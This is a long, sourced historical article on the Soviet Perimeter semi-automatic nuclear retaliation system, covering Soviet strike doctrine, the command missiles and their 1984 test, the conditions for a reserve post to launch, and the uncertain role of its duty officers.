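# Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, and the officers kept in its launch decision

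## Why Soviet planners feared losing the ability to order retaliation

Perimeter is a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack killed the people entitled to order it. It went on combat duty around January 1985. Strictly, the name refers to a backup communication system whose rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order in flight. Most writers also use it for the protected command post and the procedure that could fire those rockets. Western authors also use the nickname Dead Hand, sometimes for Perimeter and sometimes for a fully automatic scheme that Soviet designers proposed. This loose naming has fed a dispute about what the Soviet Union actually built. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009)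 reports that a senior General Staff officer told American interviewers that the Soviet side had found automatic triggering too dangerous and had stopped developing it. Several other former officials told the same interviewers that the automatic trigger existed, for use only in a crisis. Few documents have surfaced to settle the matter, so much of the argument depends on what these officials remembered and how much each was in a position to know.

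Deterrence by retaliation works because a government that expects a devastating reply has little reason to strike, even if it could destroy many of its enemy's missiles. For the attacker to expect that reply, some of the victim's missiles must be able to survive, and someone must still be able to order their launch. A decapitation strike targets the leaders, command centres and communication lines needed to give that order. It can leave most of the missiles alone, since their crews do not launch without an order.

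Soviet planners needed very few missiles to survive an attack, so it mattered even more that the order to launch could still get through. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, records interviews held between 1990 and 1992 with Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and advised its chiefs on doctrine. Danilevich said that a tenth of the original arsenal would have been enough to cause unacceptable damage. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack and estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. To prevent retaliation by hitting missiles, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them. Cutting the link between the leaders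 and the missiles looked easier, at least on paper. Danilevich recalled that Soviet planners treated this kind of attack, called decapitation, as a theory in its own right, alongside the counterforce strike on silos. They worried, among other things, that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst at very high altitude would knock out the command system's electronics.

### When to fire back

A country under missile attack can fire back at different moments, and its choice determines how much its leaders know when they decide. An American intercontinental missile needed about thirty minutes to reach Soviet territory. Danilevich said that an early Soviet radar near Riga gave five or ten minutes' warning, so it would have first detected the missile around minute 20 to 25. The table shows the three postures on this timeline. The times are round figures for an attack from American soil; missiles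 fired from submarines or from Europe would arrive sooner.

| Posture | When the missiles leave, with the US launch at minute 0 | What the leaders know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before minute 30; with radar warning alone, in the last five or ten minutes before impact | Sensors report incoming missiles, and nothing has exploded |
| Launch under attack | Just after minute 30, with more warheads still on the way | The first nuclear explosions have occurred on home territory |
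| Retaliation after ride-out | After the attack has ended, with no fixed deadline | The attack is certain, and some of the damage is visible |

Launch on warning saves the most missiles but leaves the least time to find a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) ranks it as the riskiest arrangement because a provocation or a malfunction could set off a catastrophe within minutes. Riding out an attack before retaliating removes that danger, but most of the missiles, and perhaps the leaders, may be lost before anyone gives an order.

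The Russian terms do not correspond exactly to those in the table, which makes the testimony harder to interpret. Danilevich used "retaliatory-meeting strike" for missiles launched on data from the early-warning system, which is launch on warning, but elsewhere in the same interviews Hines and colleagues translated the phrase as launch under attack. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence-industry official whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, used it only for a strike ordered after the first explosions. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) listed only first strike, launch on warning and retaliation, without a separate category for launch under attack. So when a veteran recalls that the Soviet Union adopted the "retaliatory-meeting strike" around 1980, the phrase alone does not show whether its leaders meant to wait for an explosion.

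### The choice of ride-out

For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union could hardly have retaliated. Crews could not keep its early intercontinental missiles fuelled for long, so the missiles stood empty. By Danilevich's account, fuelling took five or six hours, and fitting the warheads, which the military stored separately, took another two or three. A missile that took this long to prepare would not survive an attack. He said the aim was to wait as long as possible and still strike first. This changed in about 1970, by his dating, with the arrival of a missile that was kept in a silo with its fuel sealed inside and its warhead attached, ready to launch in a minute or two.

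Once retaliation had become possible, the Soviet Union had to decide what kind to plan for. The question arose when rival design bureaus competed for contracts, each promoting its own missile and its own idea of how the country would use it. Participants called the dispute the "small civil war". According to Podvig, the government appointed a high-level commission to resolve it, and the commission recommended a "deep second strike", his other name for retaliation after ride-out. The decision favoured hardened silos and missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Western analysts usually associate such missiles with first strikes. Podvig links them to retaliation in *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), because if only a handful of some 200 heavy missiles will survive, it is far better for each survivor to carry ten warheads than one.

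Planners at the time also considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because Soviet radars would detect an attack too late for leaders to deliberate. The United States had radars close enough to the Soviet Union to pick up missiles early in their flight, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable near American territory. Work on early-warning satellites began in the early 1970s, but Podvig judges that they could confirm what the radars showed without adding much time for a decision. Launching quickly also seemed less necessary because US missiles lacked the accuracy for a disarming strike on silos through the 1970s, and the Soviet side expected a good share of its force to survive an attack. Soviet witnesses at a 1994 conference, whom Burr and Savranskaya quote, also recalled that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin flatly forbade even discussing the idea.

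The commission chose ride-out, but it is less clear how firmly the country held to it. Danilevich said that the General Staff still planned for a first strike during the 1970s, on the theory that whoever struck first would win, and dropped the pre-emptive option only around 1979 or the early 1980s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues from Soviet archival documents that the missile force could not have carried out a successful first strike and that the country never tried to acquire the means for one. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the commission was deciding what to build, while Danilevich was describing what staff officers wrote into war plans. He also insisted that nobody took the idea to the political leadership as a practical proposal. Still, his testimony is evidence against the claim that Soviet officers thought only of retaliation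 from 1970 onwards. The commission's choice, rather than the war plans, mattered for the design of the command system because the designers worked to it.

Riding out an attack meant sending the order to fire after the bombs had fallen, through whatever was left of the command network. According to Podvig, the Soviets were confident that enough missiles would survive in their silos to retaliate, provided that the command system could still reach them. The designers also had to guard against an unauthorised launch, so they studied how many people should take part in the decision. According to Khromov, they aimed to make such a launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

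### How an order was supposed to reach the missiles

This work produced a procedure with two separate commands, and much of what people say about Perimeter makes sense only if you know about both. Podvig reconstructs the procedure largely from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces. By this account, the combat systems physically could not carry out a launch order in ordinary peacetime.

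The early-warning system would detect an attack first and grade the alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The early-warning army's command centre, perhaps together with that of the Air Defence Forces, probably checked the alarm before passing it up, though Podvig thinks the gravest alarms may have gone up automatically and been checked afterwards. The alarm then reached the General Staff's command centre, where the duty officer would open a conference call with the leadership over Kavkaz, a secure network. The call is believed to have included at least the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. No outsider has a reliable list of the participants, but Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not act alone.

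If the people on the call agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget. This command makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and it allows a protected reserve command post to issue that order itself if set conditions are met. Podvig argues that the leaders would not have needed overwhelming proof before giving the preliminary command, because it does not itself launch or destroy anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only then would the leaders decide whether to send the launch order, the separate command that fires the missiles. Podvig, relying on Khromov, thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not retaliated.

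These arrangements took time to put in place. Danilevich remembered that there was once no real special procedure, and that the military devised one involving several people because flocks of geese and similar things kept causing false warnings. The Cheget briefcase terminals came later, entering service in about 1985, at nearly the same time as Perimeter.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, a reference page from the late 1990s, gives a different account. It states that the whole Soviet command system relied on launch on warning, and that the General Staff held the unlocking and launch codes and could start an attack with or without political permission. The claim about the codes is compatible with Podvig's account, since officers can hold codes that are useless until the preliminary command arrives. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether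 officers could bypass the political leaders. The Federation lists its sources without tying any of them to this claim, and most of its detail concerns Russia in the 1990s. Podvig cites a former insider, Yarynich or Khromov, for each of the conference call, the preliminary command and the wait for explosions. He cites only his own earlier publications for the grading and checking of alarms, and he marks several steps as likely rather than known. His account is better supported, but it doesn't prove what an officer with the codes could have done in an emergency.

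Even if the procedure worked as Podvig describes, it had a weakness. The leaders were to wait for the first explosions before sending the launch order, which protected the country from false alarms. But an enemy attempting a decapitation strike would try to kill them with those first explosions, before they could send the order.

### What sharpened the fear by the early 1980s

Waiting out an attack had seemed acceptable around 1970, but American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten hardened silos, and the Soviet Union could no longer count on most of its force surviving a full attack. In the early 1980s, Podvig writes, it began moving from ride-out towards launch under attack. It strengthened its missiles and silos so that a missile could still take off after warheads had struck the silos next to it. Leaders would still wait for explosions before deciding to retaliate. But the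 order now had to get through in the minutes between the first explosion and the arrival of the remaining warheads, whereas the time available had previously been open-ended.

The time available to order retaliation shortened in late 1983, when NATO began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In January of that year Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as General Secretary, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile from America, according to a Soviet record that the National Security Archive (2018) describes. Danilevich also gave a figure of six minutes. He added that Soviet air defences had not been designed to detect such missiles, and that the General Staff saw them as a threat to the country's political and administrative centres. Cruise missiles worried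 the General Staff because there was no means of detecting them at all. Six minutes left little time for an alarm to pass through one or two command centres and for senior officials then to hold a conference call.

Witnesses disagree about how close to war Soviet officials thought they were. In speeches of March and May 1981, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The intelligence effort that followed, Operation RYaN, took its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In November 1983, two months after a Soviet satellite system had falsely reported American launches, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for attack. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but denied that there had ever been a "war scare"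 in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated because it did not understand military affairs.

The documents published by the National Security Archive date from the time, which gives them an advantage over his recollection. They include a General Staff journal article of February 1984 that repeats Ustinov's point. The documents are better evidence of what leaders told their subordinates and the public than of what staff officers privately expected. Danilevich said the planners habitually started from the worst case, and he traced the habit to June 1941, when the German invasion caught the country unprepared. On that way of thinking, the possibility of a decapitation strike was enough to concern them, even if they did not believe an attack was coming.

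The procedure also depended on leaders who were in poor health. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976. According to Burr and Savranskaya's summary of the interviews, he then became inactive. He died in November 1982. Andropov died after fifteen months in office, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died after thirteen. Danilevich said that there was a power vacuum after Brezhnev, that Andropov had no time for nuclear planning, and that Chernenko did not work on it at all. In an attack, a sick man with little or no practice would have had to understand what was happening and agree on a response with his colleagues within minutes.

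Brezhnev had found it hard to order a launch even in an exercise, when he was healthier. In 1972 he, Kosygin and Defence Minister Andrei Grechko took part in the last of three General Staff exercises on the consequences of a nuclear exchange. The staff briefed them on a computer model in which an American first strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens, destroyed 85 percent of industrial capacity, and left lethal radiation across the European part of the country. Brezhnev was also to press a button for three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, who was standing beside Grechko, told Hines and colleagues that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times for assurance that this was only an exercise.

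The story comes from one man, speaking twenty years later, and the details of the damage vary between his accounts. But he was present, and in another interview he described Brezhnev trembling whenever an exercise called for a nuclear decision. He said the staff suppressed the study's results and adjusted later models to make the losses look smaller, and that the political leadership never joined such an exercise again. He did not assume that a living leader would give the order, and said calculations of mutual destruction might fail in practice because "in the end you might not find the man who will press that button". A reserve command post could stand in for leaders who had been killed, but it had no authority to fire if they froze before sending the preliminary command.

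## The command missiles that carried the launch order

To retaliate after riding out an attack, the Soviet Union had to get the launch order to silos whose cables and radio stations might have been destroyed, and an enemy might also jam the order. The reference site missilery.info, drawing on a 2004 history of the Yuzhnoye design bureau, traces Perimeter to the threat of jamming. It reports that in the early 1970s an enemy seemed able to jam the missile forces' command links very effectively, and the high command urgently needed another way to get orders to the launchers. The proposed solution was the command missile, a rocket carrying a radio transmitter. By this account, its original purpose was to help living commanders get orders through a disrupted network.

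*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes Perimeter as one of many systems for delivering a launch order. Others could use satellites, aircraft or mobile relay stations. A rocket has the advantage of waiting in a silo as strong as those of the missiles it has to reach. Once in the air, it can signal them without relying on any surviving equipment in between. The first command missile reached a height of 4,000 kilometres in its tests. From that height, a transmitter has a direct line of sight to places nearly 6,000 kilometres away in every direction, an area that includes most of the Soviet Union.

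### From the command post to the silo

Much of what outsiders know about the route of a launch order comes from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) by Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command. Blair interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key details. A second description appears in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. It isn't fully independent of Blair. According to its notes, his later work is a main source, and almost no information on the command system is available.

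In Blair's description, a protected radio bunker sends the launch order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles as far as 600 miles away. Low-frequency waves follow the curve of the earth and penetrate some depth of ground, so the antenna can be buried. According to a chronology of one military unit, which Podvig published in translation, the first demonstration that deeply buried antennas could work took place between 1975 and 1980. In 1981 surveyors measured the conductivity of the rock at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, and confirmed that radio waves passed through it unusually well. Construction of a command post there began the following year.

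When the order arrives, equipment at the command missile's launcher records it and fires the missile. The missile broadcasts the launch order continuously in flight, along with the codes that unlock the combat missiles. A silo that misses the message at first, perhaps because explosions have disturbed radio reception, can pick it up later.

Each silo has an antenna and a receiver for this signal. Ordinarily, a launch order goes to a crew in a regiment's underground command post, and the crew launches the missiles. A broadcast from a command missile bypasses the crew. Podvig writes that the silo missiles that had survived an attack would launch automatically. They could therefore launch even if the regiment's post had been destroyed and everyone in it killed.

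Accounts differ on how long the broadcast would last. Blair puts the flight at 30 minutes, while *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a transmission time of 20 to 50 minutes. According to missilery.info, the first test flight peaked at about 4,000 kilometres and covered 4,500 kilometres over the ground. A body in free fall takes about 48 minutes to travel such an arc, so 30 minutes looks too short for the original silo-based rocket, although it could be right for a smaller one.

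### Development and tests

The Soviet government assigned the command missile to the Yuzhnoye bureau in Dnepropetrovsk by decree 695-227 of 30 August 1974. According to missilery.info, the bureau completed a preliminary design in December 1975. A design bureau known as LPI, after the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute, developed the radio equipment, and the Strela enterprise in Orenburg produced the head that housed it. The head had to keep a constant orientation in flight for the radio to work, so its designers steadied it with jets of cold compressed gas, borrowing from an earlier project to save time and money.

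Engineers brought two experimental silos into use at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan and built a command post to launch the rocket remotely. Lieutenant General Korobushin, first deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, led the state commission in charge of the flight tests. This role gave him direct knowledge of the hardware, and he was later one of the officials American interviewers questioned about the automatic trigger.

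The first rocket flew successfully on 26 December 1979. It carried a stand-in for the transmitter, so the flight tested the launch sequence, the trajectory and the head's other systems, but not the broadcast. The programme had set aside ten missiles, but the commission decided that seven launches were enough. Six had succeeded and one had partly succeeded.

During the tests, Soviet forces also launched combat missiles on orders that the command missile's head transmitted in flight. They used three types of intercontinental missile, which NATO called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. They had fitted the launchers with extra antennas and new receivers, and the missile forces later made the same changes to all their launchers and command posts. Other teams exposed the equipment to the effects of nuclear explosions at laboratories in Kharkov and Arzamas and at the Novaya Zemlya test site, and reported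 that it withstood more than the military had specified. All these results come from the organisations that built the system, and no outside body has published a check on them. The closest to an outside check is the American tracking of the November 1984 launches.

The system went on combat duty in January 1985, but sources disagree about its dates. One passage on missilery.info dates the end of the flight tests to March 1982 and another to 1986, without explanation. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, dates the system's introduction to 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. January 1985 has better support because it appears with the detailed development record, though many later articles that repeat it seem to have copied that record.

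Writers also confuse the missiles' designations, and the errors can mislead a reader about who built the system.

| Designation | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 15A15 | The MR UR-100 (SS-17), which Yuzhnoye first meant to convert |
| 15A16 | The MR UR-100 UTTKh, an improved SS-17, which it converted in the end |
| 15A11 | The resulting command missile |
| 15B99 | The command missile's head, with the transmitter |
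| 15P011 | The silo-based complex as a whole |

Zak's *MR-UR-100 missile* lists Perimeter as a variant of the MR UR-100, which confirms the identification in the table. It dates the flight tests of the improved version to between 1977 and 1979, so Yuzhnoye was converting a missile that had only just finished its trials. Ryabikhin mistakenly calls the 15A11 a modified UR-100. The Russian news outlet RBC makes a similar mistake in its January 2026 explainer, *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*. It names the base missile as the "UR-100 UTTKh" and gives its index as 15A30, which belongs to the UR-100N, or SS-19. Despite the similar names, the UR-100 family came from Vladimir Chelomei's bureau, Yuzhnoye's rival in the "small civil war" over missile contracts.

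### Later carriers and a wider audience

The silo-based rocket stayed on duty until June 1995, when Russia withdrew it under the START I arms-control treaty. By then it had mobile counterparts, including Gorn ("horn"), which used the Pioneer, a medium-range missile carried on a heavy truck and known to NATO as the SS-20. An anonymous article, *System "Perimeter"*, places Gorn with the 249th Missile Regiment at Polotsk, in Belarus, but describes the reports about it as unconfirmed. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also reports that command missiles based on the Pioneer existed, citing Blair and a 1994 history of the Dnepropetrovsk rocket industry.

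The next version, Perimeter-RTs, used the Topol (SS-25), a road-mobile intercontinental missile. According to the anonymous article, the system entered service in December 1990. This fits Blair's 1993 statement that the emergency rockets were in SS-17 silos or on SS-25 launchers. Mobility gave the command missiles a second way to survive, since an attacker cannot aim at a launcher without knowing where it is.

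The names of the newer systems are uncertain. The Topol version and a successor are sometimes called Sirena and Sirena-M, but according to missilery.info, Barrier and Granit replaced the first command missile. The sources for these names don't give a development history comparable to the one for the 15A11.

While the flight tests were still under way, the government also told the designers to extend the system to missile submarines, to long-range and naval aircraft on the ground and in the air, and to the command posts of the air force and navy. Podvig places the extension to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers in later versions of Perimeter. Most radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the signal may not have travelled straight from the rocket to a submarine. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the stations that normally relay orders to submarines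 and bombers could probably pick up the broadcast and pass it on, and the vessels and aircraft could probably also receive it directly.

A bomber or submarine that received the order still needed its crew to carry it out. Blair claimed that truck-mounted missiles would fire automatically, like those in silos. Podvig and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describe crewless launch only for silos, so the evidence for it is much stronger for silo missiles than for truck-mounted ones.

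### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, according to Blair, American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that the Soviet Union launched 40 minutes apart. The test seemed unremarkable, but his interviews later persuaded him that it had exercised the whole chain.

The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent a message that enabled a radio station in the Moscow military district to issue a launch order. The station sent the order to an SS-20 command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The SS-20 took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

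Russian accounts disagree about the command missile. RBC, relying on the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports that it took off from the Polotsk area, about 1,500 kilometres from Kapustin Yar. *System "Perimeter"* identifies it as a 15A11, the silo-based rocket derived from the SS-17. In both accounts, it triggered the launch of an SS-18 at Baikonur, whose warhead section came down at the Kura range on Kamchatka.

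Blair's version is better supported. He published it nine years after the event, after interviewing people who had worked on the system and American officials, whose government had tracked the launches. American sensors could also establish where a missile was launched. The Russian accounts appeared decades later and cite no witness or document for the Polotsk launch, and RBC misidentifies the base missile in the same passage. However, Blair does not identify his interviewees or say which details the Americans confirmed.

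The Polotsk story may have arisen because the regiment there reportedly operated Gorn. If so, it supports Blair's claim that the rocket was an SS-20, since Gorn was one. The rocket's type is more certain than its launch site, because even if it did take off near Polotsk, an SS-20 from the local regiment is more likely than a 15A11, which needed a silo and had flown its tests from Baikonur.

Blair's timing is harder to reconcile, because he gives a command missile 30 minutes in flight, but the SS-18 took off 40 minutes after the SS-20. Either the SS-20 flew for longer than that or the SS-18 launched some time after it received the order, but he doesn't say which.

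The test sent the order through every link, from the General Staff to the silo, about two months before the system went on duty. If the Yuzhnoye history is right about the earlier series, a command missile had already launched another missile.

### Automatic execution and the decision to launch

In the 1984 test, the SS-20 took off on a radio command and the SS-18 took off on a signal from the SS-20. Both launches were automatic in the sense that equipment carried out an order it had received. The receiver in a silo can check whether a message has the right code, but it cannot detect whether the country is under attack or whether a person or a computer composed the message. The decision to launch comes earlier, at the command post that issues the order, and the same rockets and receivers would work whether an officer or a circuit made that decision.

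Many descriptions of Perimeter blur the difference between carrying out a launch and ordering one. Ryabikhin, for example, describes it as an automated system that could deliver a strike even when the personnel at the missile units were dead. This claim is about execution, and the test record supports it. Blair went further and wrote that the radio station itself would form the order from sensor data, with only a small team present for mechanical tasks. A successful launch on Kamchatka's range cannot confirm this, because the SS-18 would have behaved the same way if officers had sent the order by hand. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* accepts that silo missiles could fire without their crews, but says that a human order launches the command missiles.

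A crew that receives a launch order by the ordinary route may hesitate, query it or refuse. An order from a command missile bypasses the crew, so nobody at the silo has that chance, and a mistaken order would reach every working receiver within range. The last human check, if there was one, therefore lay with whoever could launch the command missiles.

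## Who decided what, step by step

If the leadership was out of reach, the duty officers of a reserve command post were the ones who could launch the command missiles. Their decision was the fifth of six steps, and they could act only if the earlier steps had gone a certain way. The table follows the accounts of Podvig and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in which officers make the last decision.

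| Step | Who or what acts | On what information | Can they decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Satellites, radars and computers raise an alarm, and duty officers assess it | Signs of missile launches and the tracks of incoming missiles | Officers can report the alarm as false, but may be unable to hold it back |
| 2. Preliminary command | The General Secretary, probably with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | The alarm and the officers' assessment, or the state of a crisis | Yes, and the reserve post then has no authority to fire |
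| 3. Wait | The leaders and the General Staff's command centre | Reports of nuclear explosions | Yes, the leaders can choose not to retaliate |
| 4. Checks | Equipment at the reserve command post | Sensor readings and the state of the communication links | No |
| 5. Officers' decision | The duty officers at the reserve command post | The results of the checks | Nothing launches from the post unless they act, but their orders are unknown |
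| 6. Command missiles | Rockets, and receivers in the silos | A launch order with valid codes | No, although bomber and submarine crews could |

### From the alarm to the preliminary command

The officers who first see an alarm have less power over it than popular accounts suggest. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated several missile launches from the United States. A computer passed the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and the alarm apparently went on from there to the General Staff without anyone's approval. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, could not keep it from his superiors. He found nothing on the visual display to confirm the launches and reported that the alarm was false. By Podvig's reconstruction, this report followed the alarm up the chain.

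*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a lock at this stage that kept the supreme commander (the national leader) from sending a launch order until the early-warning system had issued a "missile attack" signal. As a rule, satellites had to detect the launches and radars had to confirm them. Radar data alone could be enough, since the satellites did not cover every possible launch site, but the system might then apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer. To strike first, the leader would have needed the defence minister to join him in ordering the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The chapter does not list this signal among the conditions for a launch by a reserve post, and it is unclear whether the lock applied there.

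The leaders' part in the delegated procedure is to issue the preliminary command, which readies the command network and authorizes the reserve post. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* treats the permission to the reserve post as a separate act, which the supreme commander would probably perform at the same time. Podvig notes that his "preliminary command" combines a permission and a direct command, which Yarynich's 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, kept apart. If these were separate, leaders could in principle have readied the missiles without giving the reserve post authority, though none of these accounts describes a plan to do so.

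Normally the leaders would send the preliminary command after an alarm. But once the forces were on high alert, the leaders could send it without one, based on their judgment of the crisis. The reserve post might then hold its authority for as long as the crisis lasted, rather than for the half hour of a missile's flight.

Accounts differ on who had the right to take this step. Nicholas Thompson, an American journalist, wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* in 2009. In a radio interview published that year by KPBS, a Californian public broadcaster, he said that somebody in the defence ministry had to turn the system on in a crisis. Podvig, citing Yarynich, says that the preliminary command required the national leadership's authorization. Podvig's version is better supported, because Yarynich had served in the missile forces and wrote about the procedure in detail, while Thompson was summarizing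 it for a radio audience. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since Thompson had also interviewed Yarynich for the *Wired* article.

### The three conditions

If the leaders and the General Staff survived the first explosions and stayed in contact, the decision remained theirs. The reserve post could issue a launch order only if all three of these conditions held:

1. The leadership had authorized it in advance.
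2. Nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet territory, and the post had confirmation of them.
3. The post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

The sources differ on the third condition. In *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the condition is only that contact with the supreme commander has failed, but either the central command centre or a reserve centre can launch, each with its own codes. Podvig, writing about the reserve post alone, says the General Staff's centre must have been lost as well. The two versions fit together as an order of succession, in which the General Staff's centre could act if contact with the leader was lost, and the reserve post could act only if contact with that centre was lost too.

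Other writers give much the same conditions. Blair (1993) names lost communications with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations as the main triggers, but describes the launch that follows as automatic. Thompson lists all three conditions in the order the equipment would test them: someone switches the system on, it checks for evidence of a nuclear hit, and it then tries to reach the defence ministry. He says the system shuts off if it makes contact, whereas in Podvig's account the command posts keep waiting for an order.

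This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accounts share informants. Podvig takes the conditions at the reserve post from Yarynich's book and from *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which Podvig edited. The chapter in that book drew on Blair and on earlier writings by Yarynich. What is known about the conditions therefore comes mainly from Yarynich, a retired officer, and from the people who talked to Blair. No Soviet document that sets them out has come to light.

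The third condition also has a weakness, because equipment can detect that a link is silent but not why. The leaders may be dead, or they may be alive and the cable broken. Using several separate channels would make a broken cable a less likely explanation, and the Soviet network had many. It is unknown how long the silence had to last, or on how many channels. A short wait would increase the risk of acting while the leaders were still alive, whereas a long one would give the remaining warheads time to arrive.

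### How the post would detect explosions

The second condition depended on sensors, but there is little evidence for them. Popular accounts describe four kinds, which detect seismic shock, light, air pressure and radiation.

Seismic sensors are the best attested. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a nuclear attack identification system that "apparently" included detectors of seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions, so even this evidence is tentative. Seismic detection was at least practical, since both superpowers had been using seismometers for decades to detect each other's underground nuclear tests.

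A weaker source, Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and over-pressure data, over-pressure being the rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes. The article isn't reliable on technical points. It says the command missiles climbed thirty miles, but the first one reached about 4,000 kilometres in its tests. Radiation detectors have the least support because neither Beudot nor the chapter names them, though the chapter's "other effects" could cover radiation, light and pressure.

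Combining several kinds of sensor would have helped distinguish a nuclear attack from a natural event. An earthquake shakes the ground and lightning produces a flash, but it is hard to think of a natural event that does both and also sends out a strong blast wave. The signals also travel at very different speeds. A seismic wave covers 1,500 kilometres in three or four minutes, while a pressure wave moving at the speed of sound needs more than an hour. If the post was far from the likely targets, pressure sensors would have been useful only near those targets, reporting by cable or radio links that could survive the attack.

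None of these accounts gives the number of sensors or their locations, or explains how many had to detect a nuclear explosion before the equipment registered one. It is also unclear whether one explosion was enough. Podvig and the chapter both refer to explosions in the plural, but neither gives a minimum. It is unknown whether the reserve post's equipment or officers would have allowed for an accident, as living leaders might have.

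### The officers in the bunker

The best-known description of the officers at the reserve post is by the American journalist David E. Hoffman, who named his 2009 history of the end of the arms race, *The Dead Hand*, after the system. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary on his website, describes how Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic system and built a semi-automatic one. It left the launch decision to three surviving duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, quotes him as calling them "relatively junior duty officers". They would have no communication with the outside world and nobody to negotiate with.

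Because of the third condition, the officers would receive the power to launch only when they could no longer reach anyone senior enough to ask. They could not check a reading with the General Staff or find out whether the leaders had meant to retaliate against an attack of this size. They would know only what their instruments showed and that the leadership had given its permission at some earlier point.

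Thompson described the crew differently. In the KPBS interview, he said the ability to launch passes to "some junior official in a bunker". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, summarised his *Wired* article as giving the authority to a single man with a launch button. Thompson may have meant the officer in charge of a shift of three, which would be consistent with Hoffman's account. Hoffman's figure is more specific, and Beudot also gives three officers, although Beudot may be repeating Hoffman. Few people who worked on the system have talked to Western writers, so Hoffman and Thompson may well have relied on some of the same people.

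The location of the bunker in 1985 is also uncertain. Beudot puts the officers under the Ural Mountains, probably because of the command post at Kosvinsky Kamen. But construction there began only in 1982, and in the November 1984 test the launch order came from a radio station in the Moscow military district, so the first crews may have worked much closer to Moscow.

Podvig states that no outsider knows how much autonomy the officers had in starting a retaliatory strike, which is the most important gap in all these descriptions. They may have had orders to launch as soon as the conditions held, in which case refusing would have been a breach of duty, or orders to weigh the situation first. Podvig leans towards the view that a launch would still have required someone in the chain of command to assess the situation as a whole. He infers this from evidence that the system never ran in automatic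 mode, not from any instruction to the crew.

It is also unknown whether all three officers had to agree to a launch, which would greatly affect the chance of it being blocked. Suppose each officer independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing. If a launch needed all three, the chance of at least one refusing and blocking it would be about 27 percent. If any one of them could launch alone, all three would have to refuse to block it, and the chance would be 0.1 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because three people sharing a bunker would influence one another.

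A refusal at one post might not have prevented a launch. Podvig writes that the preliminary command would authorize "at least one" of the backup centres. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* mentions airborne and rail-mounted command centres that the military could send out in a crisis, as well as hardened underground posts. If several of these held the same permission and met the same conditions, a crew that declined to fire could stop only its own launch order.

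### Automated and automatic

The automated and automatic modes differ only at the fifth step of the sequence. In automated mode, machines gather and check the data, and an officer makes the final launch decision. In automatic mode, the system launches as soon as the three conditions hold, with no human decision after the preliminary command. Both use the same leaders' authorization, sensors, test for lost contact and command missiles.

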